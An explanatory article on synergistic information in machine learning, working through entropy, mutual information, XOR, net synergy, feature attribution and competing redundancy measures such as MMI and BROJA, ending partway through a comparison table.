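# Synergy in machine learning: information that features carry only in combination

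## What synergistic information is

Synergistic information is information about an outcome that several variables carry together but none carries alone. The idea belongs to information theory, the mathematical study of uncertainty and communication, and researchers use it in neuroscience, genetics and machine learning. In machine learning, the variables are *features*, the quantities a model uses to make its prediction, such as the columns of a table, the words of a sentence or the pixels of an image. The outcome is the *target*, which may be a label in the data or the model's output.

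Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, illustrate synergy with two letters, one containing an encrypted message and the other explaining how to decrypt it. The information is synergistic because a recipient can read the whole message with both letters but learns nothing about it from either one alone. If both letters instead contained the same unencrypted message, the information would be redundant because either letter would be enough. Griffith and Koch give a less artificial example in *Quantifying synergistic mutual information*, noting that more than a dozen genes cooperate in specifying human eye colour.

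### Entropy and mutual information

To say how much of a message a letter carries, one needs a unit. The *entropy* of a variable Y, written H(Y), measures the uncertainty about its value before anyone observes it:

H(Y) = Σ p(y) log₂ (1/p(y)),

where the sum runs over the possible values y and p(y) is the probability of each. A fair coin has two values of probability ½, each contributing ½ × log₂ 2 = ½, so its entropy is 1. The unit is the *bit*, a word that Claude Shannon, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), credited to J. W. Tukey. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin has none.

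*Mutual information* is the average reduction in that uncertainty from learning another variable:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X),

where H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains after one learns X. Let Y be the fair coin and X a friend's report of how it fell. A friend who always reports correctly supplies 1 bit. A friend who answers without looking supplies 0 bits, and one who is right nine times in ten leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty and so supplies 0.53. Mutual information is zero only when the two variables are entirely independent, which is not true of the ordinary correlation coefficient. It also extends to groups of features without any new definition: I(X₁,X₂;Y) treats the pair as one variable whose values are the combinations of X₁ and X₂.

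### The XOR function

The standard example of synergy is the exclusive-or function, XOR, whose output is 1 when exactly one of its two input bits is 1. If the inputs are independent fair coin flips, the four possible input pairs are equally likely.

| X₁ | X₂ | Y = X₁ XOR X₂ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | ¼ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | ¼ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | ¼ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | ¼ |

The output is 1 in two of the four rows, so H(Y) = 1 bit. If an observer learns that X₁ = 0, the first two rows remain. Y is 0 in one and 1 in the other, so the observer is as uncertain about Y as before. The same happens if X₁ = 1, so I(X₁;Y) = 0 bits, and by symmetry I(X₂;Y) = 0 bits. Learning both inputs leaves one row and no uncertainty about Y, so I(X₁,X₂;Y) = 1 bit.

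Neither input to the XOR function alone gives any information about the output, so the one bit they give together cannot belong to X₁ alone, to X₂ alone, or to information they share. Griffith and Koch therefore conclude that the whole bit is synergy. Machine-learning papers still use XOR to introduce synergy, including *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025).

### Redundant, unique and synergistic parts

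XOR is an extreme case, and most groups of features carry a mix of several kinds of information. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed a framework now called *partial information decomposition*, or PID. It divides the information that two features carry about a target into four parts. *Redundancy* is information that each feature supplies on its own. Each feature also has a *unique information* part, which is what it supplies and the other does not. *Synergy* is information that only the pair supplies.

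Two further toy cases show redundant and unique information in isolation. If X₁ and X₂ are both copies of a fair coin Y, each supplies 1 bit and together they still supply only 1 bit, which is pure redundancy. If X₁ and X₂ are independent fair coins and the target is the ordered pair of both results, the target has 2 bits of entropy. X₁ determines one bit and X₂ determines the other, so each feature has 1 bit of unique information. The two features supply equal amounts of information but not the same information, a distinction Griffith (2014) stresses in *Quantifying Synergistic Information*.

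Write R for redundancy, U₁ and U₂ for the two unique parts, and S for synergy. The bookkeeping is then

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S
I(X₁;Y) = R + U₁
I(X₂;Y) = R + U₂.

Shannon's formulas give the quantities on the left from the data distribution. The four quantities on the right are unknown, and three equations are not enough to determine them. *Quantifying unique information* (2013) notes that fixing any one of the four determines the rest, but classical information theory has no formula for any of them.

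Three equations are enough to determine the four parts in the XOR case. None of the parts can be negative, so I(X₁;Y) = 0 forces R and U₁ to zero, I(X₂;Y) = 0 forces U₂ to zero, and S is what is left. They are not enough when each feature is informative alone. Griffith and Koch give an example that combines a copied bit with an XOR. Each feature consists of a letter and a digit, the letter is the same in both, and the target consists of that letter and the XOR of the two digits. Each feature alone supplies 1 bit (the letter), and the pair supplies 2. The two independent coins give the same figures, though intuitively they involve no synergy. A fourth equation has to come from a definition of redundancy, and researchers have proposed at least 19 approaches without agreeing on one. Under Williams and Beer's own definition, the two coins have 1 bit of redundancy and hence 1 bit of synergy.

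### Net synergy

One combination of the parts needs no extra definition. Subtracting both single-feature equations from the joint one cancels the unique parts and leaves

I(X₁,X₂;Y) − I(X₁;Y) − I(X₂;Y) = S − R.

This difference is the *net synergy*. The table gives it for the cases so far and for a mixed example from *Broadcast Channel Cooperative Gain* (2025), in which each feature contributes one bit of its own to the target and the two together also contribute an XOR. All entries are in bits, and the four parts are what each example's construction suggests.

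| Example | I(X₁;Y) | I(X₂;Y) | I(X₁,X₂;Y) | R | U₁ | U₂ | S | Net synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Two independent bits | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| XOR | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Copied bit and XOR | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Own bits and XOR | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If no part is negative, a positive net synergy means there is at least that much synergy, and a negative one means there is at least that much redundancy. A net synergy of zero doesn't show whether either is present. It is zero for two features with neither synergy nor redundancy, and also for the copied bit with an XOR, where one bit of synergy cancels one bit of redundancy. Williams and Beer give a smaller example, with half a bit of each, and conclude that the score confounds the two effects.

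Net synergy is therefore a conservative measure. In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, Krishnamoorthy (2026) uses it to quickly screen pairs of table columns for those worth keeping, while acknowledging that it blends synergy with redundancy. Net synergy normally takes intermediate values. For the logical AND of two fair bits, each input alone supplies 0.31 bits and the pair supplies 0.81, so the net synergy is 0.19 bits.

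Many authors call this quantity interaction information. It is easy to confuse with co-information, a closely related quantity that has the opposite sign for two features and a target. For example, the software library dit returns a co-information of −1 for XOR and +1 for a shared bit.

With three or more features, subtracting the sum of the single-feature terms from the joint information counts some redundancy more than once. For example, three copies of one bit give 1 − 3 = −2, although they share only 1 bit. The standard extension of interaction information to three features is worse. Williams and Beer show that it equals +1 both for three copies of the target and for three-bit parity, the extension of XOR in which no pair of inputs gives any information about the target. The full decomposition distinguishes these cases, but it has 18 parts for three features and more than 5 × 10²² for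 eight.

The word "synergy" also becomes ambiguous with more than two features. In *Statistical Dark Matter*, Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2026) use it only for information that a group of variables carries jointly and no smaller subset carries, whereas Griffith and Koch count all information that no single feature carries. If the target is the XOR of two features and a third is irrelevant, the three features together have one bit of synergy under Griffith and Koch's definition and none under the stricter one.

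### Synergy and functional interaction

Synergy is distinct from the "interaction" between features that statisticians have long described. A *functional interaction* is a property of a function. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) defines it as a departure from additivity, meaning that two features interact in a function f when no sum g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) reproduces f. The one-feature terms of such a sum are *main effects*. For two binary inputs, f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0) is zero for every additive function, so a nonzero value shows an interaction. For XOR, the value is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2. *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (Friedman and Popescu, 2008) applies the same idea in a widely used statistic, H, which measures how much of a model's joint response to two features is missing from the sum of its separate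 responses to them.

Synergy depends on both the function and how often each combination of inputs occurs. If the function is still XOR and X₂ is still fair, but X₁ is 1 90% of the time, then the output is usually the opposite of X₂, and X₂ alone supplies 0.53 bits. X₁ alone still supplies nothing and the pair still supplies 1 bit, so the synergy falls from 1 bit to 0.47. If X₁ is always 1, X₂ alone determines the output and the synergy is zero.

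Synergy can also occur when the function has no interaction. Let Y = X₁ + X₂ be the number of heads in two independent fair coin tosses. The entropy of Y is 1.5 bits. Seeing one toss leaves two equally likely totals, or 1 bit of uncertainty, so each toss alone supplies half a bit. Seeing the second toss as well removes the remaining 1 bit, twice what that toss supplies alone. Together the tosses supply 1.5 bits, which is half a bit more than the sum of what they supply separately, so the net synergy is half a bit.

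The discrepancy arises partly from how predictive power is measured. König and colleagues use explained variance, the part of the target's variance that the best prediction from a given set of features accounts for. By this measure, each toss explains half the variance of the total, so there is no surplus. They prove that there is never a surplus when the features are independent and the best predictor is additive.

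When features depend on each other, they can explain more variance together than the sum of what each explains alone, even if the formula contains no interaction. In an example from König and colleagues, a student's exam score is 4 points for doing the homework plus 2 points for attending a review session, and students who did the homework tend to skip the session. Attendance alone explains none of the variance, because the average score is 3 with or without it. Homework alone explains 2.25 units, and both features together explain 3. Measured in bits, however, attendance alone is informative, since scores of 2 and 6 occur only among students who attended. König and colleagues also construct the reverse case, in which a strong interaction and a correlation between the features cancel exactly, so that each feature explains half the variance and the pair explains all of it, as two independent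 additive features would.

In *Disentangling high-order mechanisms and high-order behaviours in complex systems*, Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2022) draw the same distinction between the rules that generate data and the statistical patterns in the data. Their example is a small set of magnetic spins in which every coupling joins only two spins and pushes them to differ. The spins cannot all differ from one another, and the dependence in the whole system exceeds the sum of the pairwise dependences. Synergy in a dataset therefore does not prove that the process behind it combines features non-additively. An interaction in a trained model does not prove that the true relationship contains one either. Friedman and Popescu warn that when features are strongly correlated, even a very accurate model can contain substantial interactions that the true relationship lacks.

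### Feature attribution

*Feature attribution* explains a model by giving each feature a number for its contribution to the output. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) describes it as distributing the prediction score over the features. Synergy is a difficulty because the list has entries for X₁ and X₂ but none for the pair, and under XOR the whole bit belongs to the pair. Scoring each input by what it supplies alone gives 0 and 0, even though the two together determine the output. Scoring each by the loss that follows its removal gives 1 and 1, a total of two bits where there is only one. Shapley values, which are averages over all orders of adding the features, split the bit into ½ and ½, the same scores that two unrelated features with half a bit each would receive. König and colleagues find the problem in data on Californian house prices, where longitude and latitude get the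 highest removal scores mostly because together they fix a location. A reader could easily take each for a strong predictor by itself. The error can also occur before there is a model to explain. Krishnamoorthy describes a patient whose risk depends on a combination of two biomarkers, neither of them predictive alone. A procedure that ranks features one at a time discards both.

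## Mathematical reasons why synergy is common

Synergy arises from ordinary sums and from labels that depend on how the parts of an input relate to each other, not only from unusual functions like XOR. Most of these cases follow from an identity that expresses net synergy in terms of the dependence between the features. The identity also shows when redundancy outweighs synergy.

### Net synergy as a change in dependence

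*Conditional mutual information*, I(X₁;X₂|Y), is the average information that X₁ gives about X₂ to someone who already knows Y. It is never negative. The chain rule of information theory splits the information that X₁ gives about the pair (X₂,Y) into two steps, and the steps can come in either order:

I(X₁;X₂,Y) = I(X₁;Y) + I(X₁;X₂|Y)
I(X₁;X₂,Y) = I(X₁;X₂) + I(X₁;Y|X₂).

Setting the two right-hand sides equal and rearranging gives

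I(X₁;Y|X₂) − I(X₁;Y) = I(X₁;X₂|Y) − I(X₁;X₂).

The left-hand side is what X₁ adds for someone who knows X₂, minus what X₁ supplies alone. That is the net synergy, so

net synergy = I(X₁;X₂|Y) − I(X₁;X₂).

Net synergy is the amount by which learning the target changes the dependence between the features. Jakulin and Bratko point out in *Quantifying and Visualizing Attribute Interactions* that it is symmetric in all three variables, so exchanging the target with a feature leaves it unchanged. *Information-Theoretical Analysis of the Neural Code in the Rodent Temporal Lobe* uses the same identity to measure whether neurons encode an animal's direction and running speed jointly or separately.

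If the features are independent, I(X₁;X₂) is zero, so net synergy equals the non-negative term I(X₁;X₂|Y) and cannot be negative. It is zero only if the features are also independent given each value of the target Y. For example, two independent coin flips have zero net synergy when the target is the ordered pair of results.

The result extends to any number of features. The *total correlation* of a group, TC(X₁,…,Xₙ) = ΣH(Xᵢ) − H(X₁,…,Xₙ), measures how far its members are from independence. Writing each mutual information as a difference of entropies gives

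I(X₁,…,Xₙ;Y) − ΣI(Xᵢ;Y) = TC(X₁,…,Xₙ|Y) − TC(X₁,…,Xₙ).

For independent features the last term is zero, so the amounts that they supply separately never add up to more than they supply together.

### Explaining away

Independent features often become dependent once the target is known, through a mechanism called *explaining away*. *Causal Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) illustrates it with an art school that requires applicants to excel at either painting or sculpture. The paper traces the idea to Kim and Pearl (1983) and to Berkson (1946), after whom it is also called Berkson's paradox. Suppose that half of all applicants excel at each skill, independently, and that the school admits everyone who excels at one or both. Two thirds of its students then excel at painting. All the students who do not excel at sculpture excel at painting, because the school would not have admitted them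 otherwise, but only half of the good sculptors do.

Among admitted students, knowing one skill gives 0.25 bits of information about the other. Among rejected applicants it gives none, because they all lack both skills. Three quarters of applicants are admitted, so by the identity, the net synergy of the two skills about admission is ¾ × 0.25 = 0.19 bits, the same as for logical AND.

Strictly speaking, explaining away requires causes that can substitute for each other, a condition that *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) calls critical. The pattern reverses when the effect requires both causes. In an example from *Qualitative Propagation and Scenario-based Explanation of Probabilistic Reasoning* (2013), flammable material and an ignition source together can cause a fire, which produces smoke. Once someone has seen smoke, evidence of an ignition source makes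 flammable material more likely. Mutual information is positive for both positive and negative dependence, so causes that are independent before the effect is observed have positive net synergy in both cases.

### Sums of independent features

The identity shows why two fair coin tosses have half a bit of net synergy about the number of heads, even though addition involves no functional interaction. If the total is 0 or 2, both tosses are known, so learning one adds nothing about the other. If the total is 1, which happens half the time, the tosses differ, so learning one gives 1 bit about the other. The average is 0.5 bits, and the subtracted term is zero because the tosses are independent.

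The surplus grows with the number of tosses. With ten tosses, each toss alone provides 0.077 bits of information about the number of heads, or 0.77 bits in total, while all ten together provide 2.71 bits. The single-feature scores therefore miss more than two thirds of the information, even though the function only adds its inputs.

Barrett (2014), in *Exploration of synergistic and redundant information sharing*, found the same effect in *Gaussian* variables, which follow a joint bell-curve distribution and have only linear relationships. Suppose two uncorrelated features each have a correlation of 0.6 with the target. Each explains 36% of the target's variance, and together they explain 72%, exactly the sum. But each feature carries 0.32 bits of information about the target and the pair carries 0.92 bits, so the net synergy is 0.27 bits. Barrett attributes the difference to the logarithm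 in Shannon's formula. The first feature cuts the unexplained variance from 100% to 64%, and the second cuts it from 64% to 28%. The second cut is proportionally larger, and information in bits measures proportional cuts.

Barrett suggests that reduction in variance may be the better measure for Gaussian variables. If so, the synergy of sums depends partly on the units used. XOR is still synergistic when measured by variance, because neither input explains any variance alone and the two together explain all of it.

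### Suppressor variables

On its own, a *suppressor variable* carries no information about the target, but it improves prediction by cancelling noise in another feature. For example, one microphone might record a voice and an engine, and a second might record only the engine. Subtracting the second recording from the first leaves the voice clear.

A minimal version uses two independent fair bits, a signal S and a noise bit N. The target is Y = S, and the features are X₁ = S + N and X₂ = N.

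- X₁ is 0 or 2 half the time, which reveals S, and 1 the other half, which reveals nothing about S. It supplies 0.5 bits.
- X₂ is independent of S and supplies 0 bits.
- The pair gives S exactly, as X₁ − X₂, and supplies 1 bit.

The net synergy is 0.5 bits. The features here are not independent, so both terms of the identity are nonzero. Given S, X₁ determines N, so I(X₁;X₂|Y) is 1 bit. X₁ gives only 0.5 bits about N when S is unknown, so I(X₁;X₂) is 0.5 bits. Because X₂ alone gives no information about Y, all four parts of the decomposition can be calculated without a definition of redundancy. X₁ has 0.5 bits of unique information, the pair has 0.5 bits of synergy, and the redundancy and the unique information in X₂ are both zero.

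The formula X₁ − X₂ is additive, so suppression, like summation, requires no functional interaction. Unlike the synergy of sums, its synergy remains when measured in variance instead of bits. X₁ explains half the variance of S, X₂ explains none, and the pair explains all of it. Barrett reports the same for Gaussian variables and describes the second feature as providing information about why the first took the value it did. Some benchmarks for attribution methods deliberately include suppressors because they are useful without being individually relevant.

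### Labels that depend on relations between parts

Many labels depend on how parts of the input relate rather than on the value of any one part. Suppose the label is whether two cards from separate, shuffled packs have the same suit. Whatever suit either card has, the chance of a match is one in four, so each card alone carries 0 bits of information about the label. The two cards together determine the label and carry 0.81 bits. XOR is the two-valued version of this label, since it records whether two bits differ.

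Synergy can involve many pixels when a shape may appear anywhere in an image. Suppose a white image of 28 by 28 pixels contains either an upright L or an upright T, with equal probability, and each shape is made of five black pixels. The shape is equally likely to be at any position, and if it runs off one edge it continues at the opposite one. Each pixel is black with probability 5/784 under both labels, so a single pixel provides 0 bits about the label, while the whole image provides 1 bit.

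Pairs of pixels are hardly more informative. The long stroke of the L contains two black pixels three rows apart in the same column, and the T contains no such pair. If both pixels are black, the image must be an L, but at a fixed location this happens in only one L image in 784. Two pixels in that arrangement therefore provide 0.0007 bits of information about the label.

A single pixel carries exactly zero information about the label only if the two shapes have equal areas, but a difference in area changes little. With shapes of 8 and 12 black pixels, a single pixel carries about 0.0004 bits. Single pixels carry so little information because the shape's position varies. If the shape always appeared in the same place, a single pixel that belongs to one shape and not the other would determine the label.

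### Random functions

We should also expect synergy in a function with no structure. Suppose the features are ten independent fair bits, and a fair coin toss chooses the output for each of their 1,024 combinations. Knowing a given five bits leaves 32 combinations, whose outputs are usually split nearly evenly between 0 and 1, so those five bits usually give little information about the output, even though all ten determine it.

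If a fraction ½ + d of the remaining outputs are 1, the uncertainty is about 2d²/ln 2 less than one bit. For 32 coin tosses, the average of d² is 1/128, which gives a shortfall of about 0.023 bits. The full table is not perfectly balanced either, and correcting for this slightly lowers the figure, so five bits supply about 0.02 bits on average. The same calculation, done exactly where few combinations remain, gives the other rows below.

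| Input bits known | Combinations left | Average information about the output (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 0.0007 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.022 |
| 7 | 8 | 0.097 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.22 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.00 |

For most Boolean functions of ten bits, any nine of the bits provide only about half of the information about the output. But nobody tries to learn most of these functions. A random function has no description shorter than its table, and knowing some rows doesn't help predict the others. Parity is hard for networks to learn even though it has a short description. The functions that occur in practice are a small and unrepresentative selection, so the calculation shows that synergy is typical of arbitrary functions, but not how typical it is of useful ones.

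### The counting argument

A more general argument is based on the number of terms in the partial information decomposition. Riedl and Rosas (2026) write in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that the number of higher-order synergy terms grows super-exponentially with the number of variables, and that this gives synergy far greater capacity than redundant or unique information. The number of terms alone does not show that synergy must dominate whenever there are many features.

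As the number of features grows, so does the share of terms in a partial information decomposition that stand for information no single feature supplies. The share is 1 of 4 terms with two features, 8 of 18 with three, 113 of 166 with four, and 6,893 of 7,579 with five. These counts alone do not show that synergy is common, because most of the terms can be zero. The terms always add up to the joint information, which cannot exceed the entropy of the target however many terms there are. For example, if five features and the target are all copies of the same fair coin flip, the whole bit belongs to the one term for information that all five features share, and the other 7,578 terms are zero.

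Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, weight the terms by size. They divide the sum of the single-feature informations by the joint information, and prove that the result is the average number of features that can individually supply a piece of the information. This value is 3 for three copies of a bit and 0 for three-bit parity, although both have 18 terms. If no term is negative, a value below ½ guarantees that more than half of the information is synergistic, meaning that no single feature supplies it. The value for the ten coin tosses above is 0.28.

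In simulations from *An Approximation Scheme for Multivariate Information based on Partial Information Decomposition* (Takimoto, 2020), the importance of synergy also depended on the strength of the interactions rather than the number of possible ones. Takimoto assumes that higher-order synergy is small in many systems, the opposite of what the counting argument suggests. The simulated systems had five feature bits and three target bits, with random coefficients on single bits, XORs of two bits and XORs of three. When the coefficients on the XORs were small, low-order terms captured most of the information, even though there are 56 possible triples and only 8 single bits. When the three-way coefficients were large, the information available without synergy was a poor approximation to the total.

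A sounder version of the argument assigns probabilities to whole distributions instead of counting terms. In *Statistical Dark Matter*, Liardi and colleagues measure the balance of redundancy and synergy in a set of variables with *O-information*, Ω, which doesn't single out a target. For three variables, Ω equals net synergy with the sign reversed, so negative values indicate synergy. They prove that for binary variables with a randomly drawn joint distribution, the average of Ω tends to minus infinity as the number of variables grows. They prove the same for random Gaussian systems. With eight Gaussian variables, they had to draw more than a thousand systems to find one dominated by redundancy.

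The sign of this result is informative, but its magnitude needs careful interpretation because O-information gives more weight to dependences that involve more variables. For example, a single bit of parity spread over n variables has Ω = −(n − 2). If every binary distribution is equally likely, Ω falls by about 0.28 bits for each added variable, but the paper's entropy formulas imply that the total correlation stays at about 0.61 bits whether there are ten variables or fifty. The dependence therefore involves more variables at once, while its total amount stays about the same.

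The result also concerns distributions drawn at random. Liardi and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether large real systems are as unbalanced. They suggest that evolution, for example, may favour redundancy because it protects organisms against errors and noise.

Noise affects the balance between synergy and the other kinds of information, even when the number of terms is fixed at four. Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2024), in *Null models for comparing information decomposition across complex systems*, drew 10,000 random Gaussian systems with two features at each of two levels of joint information. Unique information dominated most systems at 1.4 bits, and synergy dominated most at 4.3 bits. The reason is clearest when there is no noise and two continuous features determine the target exactly. Their joint information is then infinite, but each supplies only a finite amount alone, so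 the synergy is infinite.

### Correlated features

The term −I(X₁;X₂) in the identity reduces net synergy. If the features depend on each other only because both reflect the target, they are independent given the target. The other term is then zero, and net synergy equals −I(X₁;X₂).

Suppose two instruments each report the result of a fair coin flip correctly nine times in ten, with independent errors. Each report supplies 0.53 bits of information about the result. Together they supply 0.74 bits rather than 1.06, because the second report mostly repeats the first. The net synergy is the difference, −0.32 bits, and its size equals the information the reports carry about each other. Jakulin and Bratko give the example of rain and lightning, which occur together because storms cause both. Someone who already knows there is a storm learns nothing more about lightning from the rain.

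*Statistical Dark Matter* includes a proof that redundancy is at least as large as synergy, as measured by O-information, in every model where each variable depends directly on at most one other. These models include chains, trees and naive Bayes classifiers, which treat features as independent given the label. By contrast, Liardi and colleagues prove that redundancy never exceeds synergy when the target is a function of independent features.

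Models that contain only pairwise dependences can miss synergy that is present in the data. Liardi and colleagues fitted such models to data generated with dependences among three or more variables. The fitted models reproduced the means and covariances to within 1% on average, but they had higher O-information and less dependence overall, which suggests that they lost synergy. The data were synthetic, so it is still unknown how much synergy these models would lose on real datasets.

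Correlation between features does not always reduce net synergy, because it can also change I(X₁;X₂|Y). In the suppressor example, X₂ is useful because it correlates with X₁. Net synergy also depends on the signs of the correlations. For the two Gaussian features that each correlate 0.6 with the target, Barrett's formula gives the following values.

| Correlation between the features | Net synergy (bits) |
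|---|---|
| −0.2 | 1.02 |
| 0 | 0.27 |
| 0.22 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | −0.17 |

Features that rise with the target tend to be redundant if they are positively correlated with each other, and are synergistic if they are negatively correlated. Caprioglio, Mediano and Berthouze (2025), in *Synergistic Motifs in Gaussian Systems*, extend this to larger Gaussian systems. They prove that when correlations are weak, synergy dominates if the variables form two groups with negative correlations inside each group and positive correlations between them. In exchange rates and brain scans, they found that the signs of the correlations among triples of variables also predicted which sets were synergistic.

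Real features are often several measurements of one underlying thing, such as neighbouring pixels or a person's height and weight. The results for independent and random variables do not apply to such features, so the balance between synergy and redundancy in a given dataset has to be measured.

### The choice of variables

Synergy also depends on which variables describe the input. When the target is the XOR of two fair bits, X₁ and X₂, replacing the features (X₁, X₂) with (X₁, X₁ XOR X₂) preserves all the information, since X₂ is the XOR of the two new features. But the second new feature equals the target, so it supplies the whole bit alone and the synergy disappears. Similarly, in the suppressor example, replacing X₁ with X₁ − X₂ leaves one feature that equals the signal and one that is irrelevant.

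Reversibly recoding the features doesn't change the information they carry jointly about the target. It can change the information each feature carries alone, unless it recodes each feature separately, as when temperatures change from Celsius to Fahrenheit. A recoding that mixes features can therefore remove synergy or create it. For example, if X₁ and X₂ are independent fair bits and the target is X₂, the features have no synergy, but recoding them as X₁ and X₁ XOR X₂ creates one bit of synergy.

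*Disentangled Representations via Synergy Minimization* (Ver Steeg, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the point with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. In the paper's version, "grue" means green by day and blue by night, and "bleen" means the reverse. To tell from these words whether an object looks green or blue now, you need to know both whether it is grue or bleen and the time of day, and neither fact helps alone. English speakers find this vocabulary perverse, but it would suit people who live near a poisonous jellyfish that is green by day and blue by night.

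No recoding of the features removes synergy for every target. If X₁ and X₂ are independent fair bits, any two of X₁, X₂ and their XOR can serve as features, and the third is then a purely synergistic target. Whether synergy is common therefore depends on the choice of features and target. The dataset fixes the features for a model's inputs, but inside a network an analyst has to choose them.

### Learning representations with minimal synergy

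If synergy depends on the variables, a learning system could look for variables that have little of it. Ver Steeg and colleagues proposed this in 2017 to make learned representations easier to interpret. They trained an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses its input into a few internal variables, called latent factors, and reconstructs the input from them. They wanted each factor to be informative about the pixels without the others.

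Earlier methods often sought statistically independent latent factors, but independence does not prevent synergy, as XOR shows. By the identity, making factors independent removes the only term that can make net synergy negative. Ver Steeg and colleagues instead used a synergy measure from neuroscience that is zero when the factors are independent given the pixel they predict. They kept it at zero by calculating the weights of the image decoder from the statistics that link each factor to each pixel separately, instead of training those weights.

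The test used images of handwritten three-letter words, with eight possible letters in each position. Of the 512 combinations, the models were trained on the 149 that were English words and tested on the rest. Each model had nine latent factors, enough for three per letter. A spread score measured whether a factor's weights fell on one letter position (a score of zero) or several. The comparison included independent component analysis (ICA), a standard method for finding independent factors.

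| Method | Spread across letters | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal synergy, binary version | 0.558 | 12.94 | 48.12 |
| Minimal synergy, Gaussian version | 0.670 | 58.68 | 91.26 |
| ICA | 0.824 | 49.83 | 85.23 |
| Ordinary autoencoder | 1.07 | 35.98 | 73.67 |

Both minimal-synergy versions separated the letters better than the alternatives. ICA had difficulty because letters in English words are not independent. For example, a word that begins with "t" is likely to continue with "h". Only the binary version also reconstructed the images better, and the Gaussian version reconstructed them worst of the four. The task was easy in one respect, because each letter used the same image whenever it appeared in a given position. Ver Steeg and colleagues acknowledged that some synergy might be desirable or even necessary.

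Later work has taken up that possibility. Gutknecht and colleagues cite systems that learn by optimizing chosen parts of the decomposition, so that synergy becomes one objective among several rather than a defect. Riedl and Rosas describe synergy as efficient but fragile and redundancy as robust. They also report that researchers have trained models to find large-scale variables that predict their own future better than a system's separate parts do. This objective rewards synergy, whereas the 2017 method suppressed it.

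## Whether the amount of synergy is well defined

Shannon's formulas do not determine the four parts on their own, so the amount of synergy usually depends on how one defines redundancy. The data fix only the net synergy, S − R, so a definition that gives one more bit of redundancy also gives one more bit of synergy and one bit less of unique information for each feature.

This trade has limits if no part can be negative. Redundancy cannot exceed what the weaker feature supplies alone, and synergy cannot fall below zero or below the net synergy. Synergy must therefore lie between

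max(0, net synergy) and I(X₁,X₂;Y) − max(I(X₁;Y), I(X₂;Y)).

*Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo, 2026) traces this range to Goodwell and Kumar and works out where many of the proposed measures fall in it. The range shrinks to a single value when one feature carries no information on its own, as in XOR and the suppressor example, or when it adds none beyond what the other carries. Otherwise the measures can disagree.

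### The AND gate

The logical AND of two fair bits is 1 only if both inputs are 1, which happens a quarter of the time. Its entropy is 0.811 bits, and the two inputs together supply all of it. If one input is 0, the output is 0, and if that input is 1, the output equals the other input, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Knowing one input therefore leaves half a bit of uncertainty on average, so each input alone supplies 0.311 bits.

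If the two inputs supply entirely different information, redundancy is zero and synergy equals the net synergy, 0.189 bits. If they supply the same information, redundancy is 0.311 bits and synergy is 0.5 bits. The three mutual informations are consistent with both of these synergy values and any value between them.

### Three measures of redundancy

Williams and Beer compare the features separately for each value of the target. The *specific information* that a feature Xᵢ gives about the value y is

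I(Xᵢ;Y=y) = Σ p(x|y) log₂ [p(y|x)/p(y)],

where the sum runs over the values x of the feature. Their redundancy takes the smaller of the two features' amounts for each y and averages the results:

R = Σ p(y) minᵢ I(Xᵢ;Y=y).

When the AND output is 1, both inputs must be 1, and seeing one of them raises the probability of the correct output from ¼ to ½, a gain of 1 bit. When the output is 0, each input is 0 two thirds of the time, a gain of 0.415 bits, and 1 one third of the time, a loss of 0.585 bits, so the average gain is 0.082 bits. These amounts are the same for both inputs, so R = ¼ × 1 + ¾ × 0.082 = 0.311 bits, and synergy is 0.5 bits.

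*Minimum mutual information*, or MMI, is a simpler measure that Barrett introduced for Gaussian variables:

R = min(I(X₁;Y), I(X₂;Y)).

Under this definition, all the information that the weaker feature supplies alone is redundant. MMI therefore always gives the largest synergy in the range, which is again 0.5 bits for AND.

Bertschinger and colleagues proposed the third measure in *Quantifying unique information*. Researchers call it BROJA after the initials of its five authors. It rests on the assumption that unique information depends only on how each feature relates to the target, as recorded in the two tables p(x₁,y) and p(x₂,y). One considers every joint distribution Q that has the same two tables, so that only the relation between the features can vary. Synergy is what the real pair supplies beyond the least that any such pair could supply:

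S = I(X₁,X₂;Y) − min I_Q(X₁,X₂;Y),

where the minimum is over all such Q. For AND, both inputs are 1 when the output is 1, and each input is 1 a third of the time when the output is 0. In the real distribution these thirds never coincide. In another distribution with the same tables they always coincide, so the inputs are always equal. The second input then adds nothing to the first, and the pair supplies only 0.311 bits. The synergy is 0.811 − 0.311 = 0.5 bits.

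The three measures agree on AND but not in general. Suppose a signal is red, amber or green with equal probability, one sensor detects only red, and another detects only green. Each sensor alone supplies 0.918 bits about the signal, and the two together supply 1.585.

- Under MMI, the redundancy is 0.918 bits and the synergy is 0.667.
- Under Williams and Beer's measure, the weaker sensor supplies 0.585 bits about each colour, so the redundancy is 0.585 bits and the synergy is 0.333.
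- Under BROJA, the colour determines both readings, so no other distribution has the same two tables. The synergy is zero and the redundancy is 0.252 bits.

The table gives the synergy in bits for this and some earlier examples, along with the smallest value that non-negative parts allow.

| Example | Smallest possible | BROJA | Williams and Beer | MMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
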